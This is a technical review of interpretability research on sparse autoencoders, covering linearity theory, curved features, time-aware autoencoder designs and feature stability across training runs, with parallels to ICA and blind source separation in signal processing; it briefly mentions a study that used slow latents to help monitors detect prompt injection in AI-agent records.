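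They also trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods, six penalty strengths, seven image datasets and 50 random seeds per combination. The choice of method explained 37% of the variance in disentanglement scores. Method and strength together explained 59%, and the rest came from the random seed. Measures that need no labels, such as reconstruction error, did not reliably identify the good models. Settings chosen for their score on one dataset matched or beat randomly chosen settings on another dataset only 59% of the time.

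The theorem does not apply directly to SAEs, because an SAE has a linear decoder and takes activations, not raw text, as input. An SAE therefore avoids Darmois's problem if the network's features combine linearly.

### Three meanings of "linear"

The linear representation hypothesis combines three claims: each feature has a single direction, the contributions of different features add, and a linear probe can read a feature's strength. The table gives artificial activations for which different claims hold. The answers are for the feature s₁, except in the third row, where they are for the angle θ.

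| Activation | Single direction | Contributions add | Strength read linearly |
|---|---|---|---|
| (s₁, s₂) | yes | yes | yes |
| (s₁², s₂) | yes | yes | no |
| (cos θ, sin θ, s₂) | no | yes | no |
| (s₁, s₁², s₂) | no | yes | yes |
| (s₁, s₂) divided by its length | yes | no | no |

The fourth row shows why an accurate probe is weak evidence for a single direction. The weights (1, 0, 0) recover s₁ perfectly, even though the contribution of s₁ follows a parabola. The last row resembles the normalisation that language models apply to the residual stream before each layer. Chris Olah of Anthropic argued in 2024 that linearity should mean addition and scaling, a definition that allows features with several dimensions.

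*From superposition to sparse codes* tested whether activations add in an image model. The sum of the activations for a picture of an elephant and a picture of a pink ball was close, by cosine similarity, to the activation for a picture of both. Over ten such examples, the effect was statistically significant for activations but not for pixels. However, cosine similarity ignores length, so the result would be the same if the activation for the combined picture were the average of the two rather than their sum. The test also varied only whether an object was present, not the strength of a feature.

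### Why a classifier might be linear

A hidden variable affects an activation through two nonlinear steps. The variable first shapes a text or image, which the network then turns into activations. For the activations to be linear in the variable, the second step has to undo the nonlinearity of the first. Identifiability proofs give a reason to expect this from classifiers, whose last layer is linear.

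A classifier turns its final scores into probabilities with the softmax function, so the log odds between two classes equal the difference between their scores. Suppose the true log odds of "dog" over "cat" are 2z, where z is a hidden variable, and the network computes them as 4h from its activation h. If the network predicts perfectly, 4h = 2z, so h = z/2. If h were a nonlinear function of z, the network would give the wrong odds for some inputs.

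*Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process* (2024) proved a result of this kind for hidden variables on a sphere. Junze Zhou and David Klindt later extended the argument in *Complete or Sparse*. They consider n hidden variables z and assume that the class scores are a matrix W* times z. The rank of W*, written n′, is the number of independent combinations of the variables that affect the label. If the activation has m dimensions and m is at least n′, every optimal network satisfies

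h(z) = Az + ν(z)

The matrix A has rank n′. The term ν(z) can be nonlinear, but it lies in directions that the final classifier ignores.

If m is smaller than n′, the best representation is nonlinear except in special cases. The proof assumes that some linear representation is optimal and derives a contradiction. With too few dimensions, the representation must map some distinct inputs to zero, where the network gives every class the same probability. For this to be optimal, all classes would need the same readout weights. The network would then predict equal probabilities for every input, and another linear representation would do better.

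Zhou and Klindt tested this with artificial data in which eight combinations of variables determined the probabilities of 64 classes. They compared a linear encoder with a nonlinear one that had three hidden layers. The nonlinear encoder predicted better with two, four or six dimensions for all three distributions of hidden variables they tried. Both encoders were nearly perfect with eight or ten dimensions.

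*From superposition to sparse codes*, which Klindt co-wrote in 2025, argued that representations stay linear even with far fewer dimensions than hidden variables. The new theorems narrow this claim. According to them, it holds if the label depends on few enough combinations of the hidden variables, but generally not if the label depends separately on more variables than the network has dimensions.

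Much of the linearity comes from the assumption about the labels. The theorem recovers whichever quantities make the log odds linear, and these may not be the ones a person would name. If "mild" is the most likely description at 20 degrees and becomes less likely at higher or lower temperatures, its log odds may depend on both the temperature t and t². The hidden variables are then t and t², and the activation follows a curve as the temperature changes. Likewise, a day of the week can correspond to a point on a circle, the two-dimensional case of the sphere in the 2024 proof.

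The theorems also describe only the layer that feeds the final classifier. Researchers usually apply SAEs to earlier layers, whose outputs pass through further nonlinear steps, so the theorems don't directly justify assuming linearity there.

### Sparse recovery and its fit to language models

Zhou and Klindt give two sets of conditions for recovering the variables individually, not just as linear mixtures. In one, there are exactly as many neurons as hidden variables, and both the activations and the variables are non-negative. Among the optimal networks with the same total variance within classes, they choose the one with the smallest squared activations. A neuron that responds to z₁ + z₂ has the squared activation z₁² + z₂² + 2z₁z₂. Because the variables are non-negative, the last term can only add to the total, so the chosen network gives each variable its own neuron.

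In simulations without weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, 3 of 10 training runs came close to this solution within a million steps. All 10 did so with a weight decay of 0.03. The assumption that the variables are non-negative mattered more than most of the others. When Zhou and Klindt flipped each variable's sign half the time, the average correlation between neurons and variables fell from 0.99 to 0.05.

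The other set of conditions is the one relevant to SAEs. At most k hidden variables are active at once, a measurement matrix A* compresses them, and the label depends on the compressed result. If A* meets the spark condition for k active variables, and the network has at least as many dimensions as there are measurements, an optimal network preserves the information needed to recover the variables. A sparse solver given the matrix A can then find them.

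The experiment used 16 variables, 8 measurements and one to three active variables. A solver given A recovered the variables almost perfectly. Dictionary learning, which must learn the directions, as an SAE does, reached an average correlation of about 0.86 with one active variable and did notably worse with more. One active variable should be the easiest case, because every activation then points along a single atom. The encoder was linear by construction, so the experiment tested recovery but not whether training produces a linear representation.

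In this model, the data already compress the hidden variables into eight measurements. Two sets of hidden variables with the same eight measurements give every label the same probability, and the network has enough dimensions to keep all eight. Elhage and colleagues instead proposed that a language model compresses useful features because it has too few dimensions for them. For example, Korean text and HTTP requests affect the next token in different ways, and nothing in the text obviously combines them into a shared measurement first.

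The sparse theorem can describe the last layer of Gemma 2 2B only if the odds of about 256,000 possible tokens depend on at most 2,304 combinations of features. In 2017 Zhilin Yang and colleagues argued that natural language needs more combinations than typical language models have dimensions, a limit they called the softmax bottleneck. If that is true of Gemma, the sparse theorem does not apply to its last layer.

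The theorem about too few dimensions assumes that the hidden variables fill a solid region of space, but variables that are mostly exactly zero lie on thin slices of it. Neither theorem therefore covers superposition, in which a network has more sparse, separately useful features than dimensions.

Zhou and Klindt also examined GPT-2, Pythia-70M and TinyLlama, using the 100,000 most frequent single words in Wikipedia. Neurons that were easier to interpret tended to have closer counterparts in the other models, although the pattern was weaker than in image models. This is consistent with the models learning the same variables, but it does not test linearity, since two neurons can respond similarly even if both respond nonlinearly. Zhou and Klindt say the largest gap between their theory and reality is the assumption that a true sparse process generates the data.

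### Circles, helices and layers

Researchers have found features in language models that do not fit on a single direction. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024), Joshua Engels and colleagues found that GPT-2 Small and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week in one circle and the months in another. They also gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B problems such as finding the day two days after Monday. Moving the activation around the circle changed the answers, so the models use the circle.

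In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark (2025) described a more elaborate shape for numbers, a helix that combines a straight line with circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. The circle with period 10 follows the last digit. They found evidence in three models that addition works partly by combining rotations.

In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2025), Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in fixed-width text. The model represents the number of characters on the current line as a position along a curve that occupies only a few dimensions. Attention heads rotate this curve to compare the count with the line's width.

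These are strong counterexamples to the claim that every feature has a single direction, but weaker evidence against the claim that contributions add. Engels and colleagues could change the day of the week by editing only the part of the activation that contains the circle, which would be difficult if the day were entangled with the rest of the activation.

A result from small recurrent networks challenges the assumption that features can be read out linearly. Róbert Csordás and colleagues (2024) trained networks to repeat a sequence of tokens. The smallest networks stored the token at each position at a different order of magnitude, like the digits in 352. That number is the sum of 300, 50 and 2, but no linear function of it recovers the 5. Larger networks learned linear representations. This shift resembles Zhou and Klindt's threshold, although the networks and the task do not meet the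 conditions of the theorem.

### Reconstruction error

An SAE can represent a circle, but its sparsity penalty favours splitting the circle among many atoms that each cover a small arc. Four atoms, pointing up, down, left and right, can exactly reconstruct every point on a circle of radius one with at most two latents active at a time. The activations sum to 1.27 on average, while an atom pointing straight at the input needs an activation of only 1. With one atom active at a time, the average squared error is about 6.5% of the squared length for seven evenly spaced atoms and 1.7% for fourteen. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gurnee and colleagues similarly found a family of latents that each covered part of the range of character counts.

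In *Understanding Sparse Autoencoder Scaling in the Presence of Feature Manifolds*, Eric Michaud, Liv Gorton and Tom McGrath (2025) showed with a mathematical model that an SAE can use most of its new latents to cover a few curved features more finely, while rarer features remain undiscovered. Each of these latents may look like a separate, interpretable feature. They could not establish whether this happens in real SAEs.

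Large SAEs also leave part of the activation unexplained. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4's activations at one layer with the reconstructions of its 16-million-latent SAE, the model's prediction error rose to that of a model trained with about a tenth of the computation. In *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), Engels, Logan Riggs and Tegmark found that a linear function of the activation could predict about half of an SAE's error. The other half contained fewer features that the SAE had not learned, and new SAEs trained on it did worse than those trained on the predictable half.

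A better solver barely reduced this half of the error, so the one-pass encoder is probably not its main cause. Curved features could explain it, though not obviously. Doubling the number of atoms in the circle example cuts the error to about a quarter, but Engels, Riggs and Tegmark found that larger SAEs mostly struggled with the same passages as smaller ones.

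## The assumption that statistics stay constant over time

The microphone model and the sparse autoencoder (SAE) both assume that statistics stay constant over time. In real recordings, the mixing matrix changes when a speaker moves, while only the source's statistics change when a speaker pauses or shouts. Engineers use adaptive filters to track changes in the mixing, and they found that changes in the sources can make blind separation easier.

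### Tracking with an adaptive filter

How well an adaptive filter follows a moving speaker depends on the step size μ of the least-mean-squares rule. In 1976 Widrow and three colleagues divided the resulting error into a part caused by noise in the weights, which Widrow and Hoff had already studied, and a part caused by the weights lagging behind the values they should have.

A filter with one weight shows the trade-off. Suppose the input is always +1 or −1, the target contains noise of variance σ², and the best weight takes a random step of variance q at every moment. In the long run, the mean squared distance between the filter's weight and the best one is

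(μσ² + q/μ)/(2 − μ)

The table gives the two parts for σ² = 1 and q = 0.0001.

| Step size | From noise | From lag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0526 | 0.0005 | 0.0532 |
| 0.01 | 0.0050 | 0.0050 | 0.0101 |
| 0.001 | 0.0005 | 0.0500 | 0.0505 |

The total is lowest when the two parts are about equal. If the best weight never moved, q would be zero and a smaller step would always be better in the long run. Choosing a step size therefore requires a guess about how fast the best weight moves.

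### Separation by time structure

Blind separation can use changes in the sources as long as the mixing matrix stays fixed. In the two-microphone example, the mixing matrix has rows (2, 3) and (2, 1). Suppose both voices start with variance one, and then the first speaker gets louder, raising that voice's variance to four. The covariance matrix of the recordings changes from C₁, with rows (13, 7) and (7, 5), to C₂, with rows (25, 19) and (19, 17).

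The difference C₂ − C₁ has 12 in every position, so its columns point in the same direction as (2, 2), the first voice's column in the mixing matrix. The matrix 4C₁ − C₂ has rows (27, 9) and (9, 3), so its columns point along (3, 1), the second voice's column. The engineer can find the factors 1 and 4 from C₁ and C₂, because they are the only values of λ for which the columns of C₂ − λC₁ are proportional to each other.

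This calculation uses only variances and covariances, so it works even for Gaussian voices, which ICA cannot separate. The voices need only be uncorrelated, not independent. The general method is called joint diagonalisation because a single unmixing matrix makes both covariance matrices diagonal. It fails if both voices get louder by the same factor, since C₂ is then a multiple of C₁ and adds no information.

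An engineer can also get the second matrix from a stationary recording by multiplying each microphone's value by every microphone's value a fixed number of steps later and averaging the products. The sources' autocorrelations, which measure how well each source's present value predicts its later value, then take the place of the changed variances, and they must differ between sources. Lang Tong and colleagues proposed this method, AMUSE, in 1990. *On the Blind Source Separation of Human Electroencephalogram by Approximate Joint Diagonalization* (Congedo, Gouy-Pailler and Jutten, 2008), a review of such methods for brain recordings, also cites a 1994 version by Molgedey and Schuster.

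Relying on one lag is risky. *Separation of uncorrelated stationary time series using autocovariance matrices* (Miettinen, Illner and colleagues, 2014) gives an example in which one series depends on its own value three steps earlier and another on its own value two steps earlier. Both have an autocorrelation of zero at lag one, so AMUSE cannot separate them at that lag. It can separate them at lag two, where the autocorrelations are 0 and 0.3. An engineer with real data doesn't know in advance which lags will work. SOBI, a 1997 algorithm by Adel Belouchrani and colleagues, reduces the risk by combining several lags. It whitens the data, then looks for the rotation that brings all the lagged covariance matrices as close to diagonal as possible.

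No choice of lags can separate two sources that have the same autocorrelation at every lag. Pham (2000) states the condition in terms of frequencies, saying that separation is possible if no two sources have proportional power spectra. When the spectra differ only slightly, separation is possible in theory but unreliable in practice, according to the tutorial *Blind Source Separation* (2016).

Methods that use matrices from two periods work better with more matrices, because errors in estimating only two can badly distort the result. In *Blind separation of instantaneous mixtures of nonstationary sources*, Pham and Cardoso (2001) used maximum likelihood and minimum mutual information to derive algorithms for sources whose statistics change over time. One uses joint diagonalisation on a complete recording, and another processes data as it arrives.

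In brain recordings, the experiment itself can change the signals' statistics. Opening the eyes blocks the alpha rhythm at the back of the head but not the mu rhythm, which has a similar frequency, so Congedo and colleagues suggest comparing the periods before and after the eyes open. They also cite a report that SOBI can work with as few as 100 data points, while ICA needed 1,000 or more. Shorter recordings give the mixing matrix less time to change. But these methods are poorly suited to removing eye movements, because the two eyes move together and a fixed column of weights cannot describe the rotation of each eye's electric field.

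Two related techniques look for components by how their statistics change. Stationary subspace analysis, from 2009, separates the stationary part of a recording from the rest. In the example of the louder voice, it would find x₁ − x₂ = 2s₂, the only combination whose statistics stay the same. It could not isolate the first voice, because the first voice plus any amount of the second also changes between the periods.

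Slow feature analysis finds the components that change least from one moment to the next. If a component has variance one and an autocorrelation of ρ at lag one, its average squared change is 2 − 2ρ, so the slowest components have the highest ρ. For linear mixtures, slow feature analysis therefore finds the same components as AMUSE at lag one. Blaschke (2005) studied the relation between slow feature analysis and ICA based on time-delayed correlations in *Independent Component Analysis and Slow Feature Analysis*.

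### The prior in an SAE's loss

An SAE's loss is a sum over tokens. In the Bayesian reading of sparse coding, the penalty is the negative logarithm of a prior, so adding the penalties for each token corresponds to multiplying their prior probabilities. Lubana and colleagues conclude in *Priors in Time* that standard SAEs assume codes are independent across tokens and have the same distribution at every position. The number of active latents should then also have the same distribution at every position. TopK autoencoders enforce this strictly by fixing the number, while BatchTopK lets it vary between tokens.

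Lubana and colleagues tested whether activations fit this prior by estimating their dimension at each position in a text. They took activations at the same position in many texts, measured the squared cosine similarity of each pair, and took the reciprocal of the average. If the activations are spread evenly over 100 perpendicular directions, the average is 0.01 and the estimated dimension is 100. In Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, the estimated dimension rose steadily with position in the text, but it stayed nearly constant when they shuffled the tokens within each text.

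This is good evidence that the statistics change, but weaker evidence that later tokens need more active latents. Suppose every activation contains exactly one feature. If the texts draw on 10 perpendicular features at the start and 100 later, the estimated dimension rises from 10 to 100, although each activation still needs only one latent. The estimate depends on the variety across texts as well as the number of features in each activation.

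A second experiment measured how much of an activation lies in the space spanned by earlier activations from the same text. With 500 tokens of context, the share reached 80% of the variance. The calculation projects the current activation onto that space, so it requires the activation as an input and is not a forecast. Some overlap is expected by chance, since 500 random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions would capture about 22% of the variance if it were spread evenly. The overlap beyond that shows that a text's activations share much of their content.

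Lubana and colleagues also prove that an SAE with too few active latents breaks up the local structure of the data. A fixed set of k latents can reconstruct only points in a k-dimensional region, so if the activations around a point vary in more than k directions, no single set can reconstruct them all accurately. An SAE with low error must therefore use different latents for some nearly identical activations. With k = 2, for example, this happens wherever activations fill a three-dimensional region. The proof does not involve time, so it applies equally to shuffled tokens or photographs. Its relevance to text depends on the claim that context makes activations too dense for k latents to represent.

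### Splitting activations into predictable and new parts

Lubana and colleagues' alternative, Temporal Feature Analysis, divides each activation into a predictable part and a novel part. An attention layer compares the current activation with earlier ones and builds the predictable part from a weighted average of the earlier activations' codes. A standard SAE encodes the remainder. Only this novel part has to be sparse, and only its codes are assumed to be independent over time. Lubana and colleagues compare the design to a Kalman filter, a classical tracking method that predicts the next state and corrects the prediction with each new measurement.

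They trained the method and several SAEs on a billion activations from Gemma 2 2B. The method's reconstructions were no better overall than BatchTopK's. They explained 73% of the variance on stories, 79% on web text and 75% on code, compared with 72%, 79% and 75% for BatchTopK. The predictable part made up roughly three quarters or more of the reconstruction's length but explained only 11–17% of the variance on its own, while the novel part explained 64–66%. Much of the predictable part may be nearly constant, since a component that hardly changes can add to the length but adds little to the variance.

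The method did better at representing context. Lubana and colleagues split the activations for stories into slow-changing and fast-changing parts and scored each part's similarity to the codes from 0 to 1. The predictable codes scored 0.75 with the slow part, compared with 0.35–0.37 for standard SAEs. In 50 synthetic stories, the predictable codes were much more similar within an event than across events. They also reflected the correct reading of sentences such as "The old man the boat", in which "man" is a verb, while SAE codes reflected the misleading one.

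Averaging over earlier tokens makes any code smoother, so some of these results follow from the design. The results of an experiment that edited the codes are harder to explain this way. The model read a random walk of 500 tokens on a grid of nine words and learned to predict neighbouring words. Replacing the predictable code with that of another word on the grid changed the predictions as expected for four of the nine words, though two of those four also responded to edits of the novel part. Edits to standard SAE codes had essentially no such effect.

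One limit of the method is that, in a deep layer of Llama, the novel part eventually accounted for most of the reconstruction. Lubana and colleagues suggest that models discard some context in layers near the output, and that standard SAEs may suit those layers.

### Temporal and persistent autoencoders

Other designs keep the ordinary decoder and change how latents behave over time. In *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025) reserve 20% of the latents for high-level features such as the topic. An extra loss term pushes each token's high-level code to resemble the previous token's code more than codes from other texts in the batch. Without the comparison with other texts, the latents could satisfy the loss by staying constant everywhere.

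Bhalla and colleagues document the link to nonlinear ICA by citing Hyvärinen and Morioka's time-contrastive learning. Time-contrastive learning relies on differences between segments of a recording, while Bhalla and colleagues' method relies mainly on similarity between neighbours.

On Gemma 2 2B, the temporal autoencoder explained 75% of the variance, about the same as the standard designs, and its latents were better at identifying a question's subject. The choice of neighbouring token affects what the autoencoder learns. In tests on the small model Pythia-160M, Bhalla and colleagues compared each token with a random one from the preceding 25 or so. Probe accuracy rose by 0.11 for identifying which question a token came from and fell by 0.10 for parts of speech. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) points out that the design links tokens' codes but still learns to reproduce individual tokens' activations.

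Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, let training determine how long each latent lasts. Each latent has a state h, which the decoder reads, and a learned persistence λ between 0 and 0.999. If the encoder gives the activation a for the current token, the state changes by

h ← λh + (1 − λ)a

Without new activations, the state halves in about 7 tokens when λ = 0.9 and in about 69 when λ = 0.99. The rule can be rewritten as h ← h + (1 − λ)(a − h), which is the least-mean-squares rule with step size 1 − λ and a single input that always equals 1, so it has the same trade-off between noise and lag. This is only a resemblance, but Luo and colleagues cite slow feature analysis as earlier work.

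They compared four designs on Gemma 2 2B, each with 16,384 latents and a budget of 20 active latents per token. In the table, roughness is a latent's largest change between neighbouring tokens, relative to the change in the activation. For the temporal autoencoder, "slow" means the high-level group of latents. For the persistent autoencoder, "slow" means the 1% of latents with the highest λ, and "fast" means the half with the lowest λ.

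| Design | Variance explained | Roughness, all | Slow | Fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 0.73 | 0.14 | – | – |
| Matryoshka | 0.72 | 0.15 | – | – |
| Temporal | 0.70 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Persistent | 0.73 | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.18 |

The persistent design has an advantage because it reconstructs from states with more nonzero entries than the token's own code. When limited to 20 entries, its reconstruction was still in the range of the standard SAEs. Its slow latents were harder to describe from short examples, with an automatic score of 0.79 compared with 0.89 for the fast ones.

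The temporal autoencoder's division into groups seems less dependable. On Pythia-160M, Bhalla and colleagues measured a roughness of 0.09 for its high-level latents and 0.17 for the rest. Luo and colleagues trained their own version for a closely related Pythia model and found the opposite, with 0.18 for the high-level latents and 0.11 for the rest.

They also tested whether slow latents could help monitor AI agents for prompt injection, in which a web page or email contains hidden instructions. They ran Gemma on records of agents' work and trained probes to detect an injection from the latents at the end of the untrusted text. When applied up to 350 tokens later, probes on standard SAE latents fell towards chance, while the probe on slow latents kept more of the signal. But a persistent state contains earlier activations by design. A fairer comparison would be a monitor that stores the highest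 score from an ordinary probe, since it would also retain the warning.

### Wasted information and bias

An incorrect assumption about time can waste information without leading to wrong answers. Shuffling the samples does not change the result of ordinary ICA, yet ICA separates voices whose successive values are strongly dependent. Congedo and colleagues point out that it does not need successive samples to be independent because it makes no use of time order. However, ignoring time order means that ICA needs more data and cannot separate Gaussian sources.

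Changes in variance over time can even help ICA. Suppose a Gaussian source has variance 1 half the time and variance 4 the other half. Taken together, its values have a variance of 2.5 and an average fourth power of 25.5, so their excess kurtosis is 25.5/2.5² − 3 = 1.08. The source is Gaussian in each period but heavy-tailed overall. ICA can separate two such sources if their variances change independently, but not if they always rise and fall together.

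The same reasoning applies to an SAE. Shuffling all the training tokens leaves its total loss unchanged, so dependence between tokens cannot by itself make a wrong dictionary optimal. But ignoring that dependence can make a weak feature harder to detect. If a topic has strength 0.3 throughout a passage and each token's reading has noise with a standard deviation of 0.3, a single token is weak evidence of whether the topic is present. Averaging 100 tokens with independent noise reduces the standard deviation to 0.03, but a standard SAE cannot average across tokens because it encodes each one separately.

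Bias arises when the loss is lowest for the wrong features, however much data there is. If 20 stronger features are active on every token of the passage, a TopK autoencoder with k = 20 must leave the topic out or mix it into other latents. More text would not help, but a larger k might, even without using time order. Some of the failures that Lubana and colleagues attribute to a prior over time could therefore come from the limit on active latents.

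Luo and colleagues' results suggest that both problems occur. After a standard SAE latent activates, the model's later activations stay aligned with that latent's direction, and they do so for longer in natural documents than in sentences spliced together from different documents. Ordinary training had therefore already found directions that carry context, but the encoder did not use their persistence. However, adding a running average to a trained SAE worked less well than learning the dictionary and the persistence together, so the dictionary also matters. Training standard SAEs with a larger budget at later positions would help show how much of the remaining gap is due to sparsity and how much to time.

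## Repeated runs and the number of components

Even if all its assumptions hold, a decomposition depends on the algorithm's random starting values and the number of components the researcher asks for, both of which are unrelated to the sources. Brain researchers have studied both effects since the early 2000s, and both have since appeared in SAEs.

### Icasso

PCA returns the same components every time it runs on the same data, but most ICA algorithms do not. In *Icasso* (2003), Himberg and Hyvärinen distinguished two reasons for doubting a component. First, an algorithm can stop at a solution that no small change improves, and a different starting point may lead to a different solution. Researchers can detect this by running the algorithm again from random starting points. Second, a finite recording gives inexact estimates, even if the algorithm always finds the best solution. Researchers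 can detect this by resampling the data, drawing as many samples as the recording contains but allowing repeats, so that each run uses a slightly different recording.

The Icasso software runs FastICA many times with new starting points, resampled data or both, and pools the components from all the runs. It computes the absolute correlation between each pair of components, which ignores differences of sign and scale, then repeatedly merges the most similar groups until a chosen number of clusters remains. It scores each cluster by subtracting the average similarity between its members and all other components from the average similarity within the cluster. The researcher inspects a map of the clusters, trusts only the tight ones, and represents each by its most central estimate.

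Himberg and Hyvärinen tested the method on a two-minute magnetic recording of the brain from 122 sensors, which they reduced to 20 dimensions and decomposed 15 times. Eleven clusters stood out as robust, including ones from eye movements, the heartbeat, the muscles used in biting, and a digital watch. Nobody knew what the fourth most reliable component was, although it reappeared in repeated experiments and under other settings.

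Icasso suited brain imaging because ICA does not measure how reliable each component is. Wylie, Kronberg and colleagues (2021), in *Stable Meta-Networks, Noise, and Artifacts in the Human Connectome*, add that without it researchers could not compare resampled runs, because the order, sign and scale of the components are arbitrary. Icasso is still routine. *Altered dynamic functional connectivity in adults with rural left-behind experience*, an fMRI study from August 2026, used 100 repetitions to check its 20 components.

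### How many brain networks

An fMRI analysis usually starts by reducing the data with PCA. ICA then returns as many components as there are dimensions left, a number brain researchers call the model order. *Robust Data Driven Model Order Estimation for Independent Component Analysis of fMRI* reported in 2014 that researchers had no agreed way to choose it. Even knowing the true number of sources may not be enough. In simulated data with 29 sources, *Snowball ICA* found that keeping exactly 29 principal components removed much of the information about the sources, and that traces of this information remained as far down as the 1,250th component.

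*Functional Subdivision of Group-ICA Results of fMRI Data Collected during Cinema Viewing* (Pamilo, Malinen and colleagues, 2012) compared four model orders using scans of 15 people watching a silent film. The table shows how many components it took to cover three well-known brain networks, and how many components overall were unstable, meaning that their average similarity within their Icasso cluster was below 0.8.

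| Components | Attention | Default mode | Sensorimotor | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 40 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 9 |
| 58 | 5 | 5 | 4 | several |

When the number of components rose from 20 to 40, the networks mostly divided into plausible parts, but one of the 40 components combined areas from two separate components of the 20-component analysis. Stability also fell, though the share of unstable components was about the same in both analyses.

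Ray, McKay and colleagues (2013), in *ICA model order selection of task co-activation networks*, looked for the most informative numbers of components between 20 and 200. Their data were the locations of brain activity in 8,637 published experiments, each labelled with its task and the mental process under study. For each number of components, they grouped the labels into a tree according to the components they were associated with, and measured how well the tree fitted. The fit was best at 20 and 70 components, with scores of 0.51 and 0.52 against an average of 0.47. They recommend 20 for large networks and 70 for their subdivisions. The margin is small, and 50 components gave one of the two worst scores, so the peaks may be partly due to chance.

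Wylie and colleagues ran ICA on scans of 1,084 people, increasing the number of components from 2 to 300. With two components, one combined the visual and attention networks, and the other was mainly a control network with parts of the default mode network. The sensorimotor network did not appear until there were four components. It was already present in the data, since it also appeared when they repeatedly extracted two components and subtracted the most stable one after each run. A control network on the left side of the brain was part of a larger component when there were seven components, disappeared when there were eight, and returned as a separate component when there were nine. When there are more sources than components, ICA has to drop some sources or combine them, and which ones it drops can change with the number of components.

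Components were much more stable than in the film study. The median quality index stayed above 0.95 up to 300 components, whereas earlier work with fewer people and shorter scans had advised stopping at about 70. But some individual components were unstable from 30 components onwards. Wylie and colleagues attribute part of this instability to components on the verge of splitting, which appear whole in some resampled runs and divided in others. Averaging a component's index with those of its closest matches at neighbouring model orders removed many of the low values. They conclude that no model order is inherently better than another, and advise analysing several.

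### Why 30% and 0.80 can both be right

Paulo and Belrose applied the restart test to SAEs in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (January 2025). They trained pairs of SAEs on the same data in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. They then matched the latents of the two SAEs one to one, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction, each time choosing the matching with the highest total cosine similarity. They counted a latent as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7.

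By this definition, two SAEs with 32,768 latents on the small model Pythia-160M shared 42% of their latents, and two with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B shared 30%. With nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in any one SAE appeared in none of the other eight. Some of these unshared latents were easy to interpret, including one that responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. A single SAE therefore misses interpretable features that another would find.

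A few months later, Xiangchen Song and colleagues reported a much higher agreement score in *Position*, 0.80 for TopK autoencoders on Pythia-160M. Their score is the average cosine between paired decoder directions, a documented borrowing from the ICA literature, so it isn't comparable with the fraction of latents shared between runs. If half the pairs have a cosine of 0.98 and the other half 0.62, the average is 0.80, but at most half the latents are shared. The average also ignores the encoder. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports both averages and shared fractions.

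The experiments also differed in that Song and colleagues used half as many latents and, for each design, reported the settings that gave the highest agreement. Agreement was higher for more common latents, with the average cosine rising from 0.51 for the rarest to 0.96 for the most frequent. Pairs with a higher cosine also had more similar meanings. When a language model rated the similarity of automatic descriptions of paired latents from 1 to 10, pairs with a cosine above 0.58 averaged 8.3, and pairs below 0.12 averaged 1.7.

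Even after accounting for differences in how consistency was measured, studies disagree about which type of autoencoder is more consistent. Song and colleagues found TopK autoencoders the most consistent, while Paulo and Belrose found more agreement between ReLU autoencoders. The results of the largest study of the question agree with Paulo and Belrose's.

### Unstable features in stable subspaces

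In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK autoencoders on the same layer of GPT-2 and estimated the probability that each latent has a similar one in another run. They called a latent stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. The table compares several designs with 16,384 latents.

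| Design | Active latents | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 83% | 81% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 32 | 86% | 62% | 5% |
| TopK | 64 | 89% | 52% | 10% |
| TopK | 80 | 90% | 50% | 12% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88% | 62% | 3% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 88% | 72% | 3% |

HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary at several levels of sparsity at once. The ReLU design is by far the most stable, but with a similar number of active latents it reconstructs the activations less well than the others.

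The unstable latents were active less than half as often as the stable ones and tended to respond to punctuation or fragments of words. Deleting a set of stable latents hurt the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more than deleting four times as many unstable ones. More training helped only up to a point, and about 8% of latents were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

Although the unstable latents differ between runs, Gerasimov and colleagues found that they span much the same region of activation space. The researchers explain this with artificial 32-dimensional data in which 80 features had their own directions and 20 lay in a single plane. Different runs recovered the 80 almost perfectly, but the latents for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time, because a few directions can cover a plane in many ways. Independent subspace analysis likewise identifies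 a group of components but not the individual components within it.

The evidence from GPT-2 is less clear than in the example of the plane. The unstable latents effectively fill 59–65% as many dimensions as the activations have, compared with about 80% for the stable ones. A random subspace of that size would contain about 60% of any vector's squared length, so some of the overlap between runs is expected by chance. Gerasimov and colleagues found close agreement across a range of subspace sizes, but they say the explanation need not cover every unstable latent.

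Gerasimov and colleagues also built a better dictionary by pooling the latents from several runs, removing near-duplicates, keeping the 16,384 most likely to reappear and briefly training the result. It explained almost as much variance as an ordinary SAE and contained far fewer unstable latents. Icasso similarly takes its final components from the tightest clusters of many runs, but this is only a resemblance, as Gerasimov and colleagues do not cite it. Icasso also tests how much the results depend on both the starting point and the sample. Gerasimov and colleagues, like Paulo and Belrose, used the same data in every run, so their results show only the effect of the starting point.

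Finding the unstable latents may not require repeated training. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (November 2026) used six statistics from a single run to predict which latents would be stable. Given one stable and one unstable latent, the prediction ranked them correctly 87% of the time, compared with 61% for activation frequency alone.

### The amount of training data

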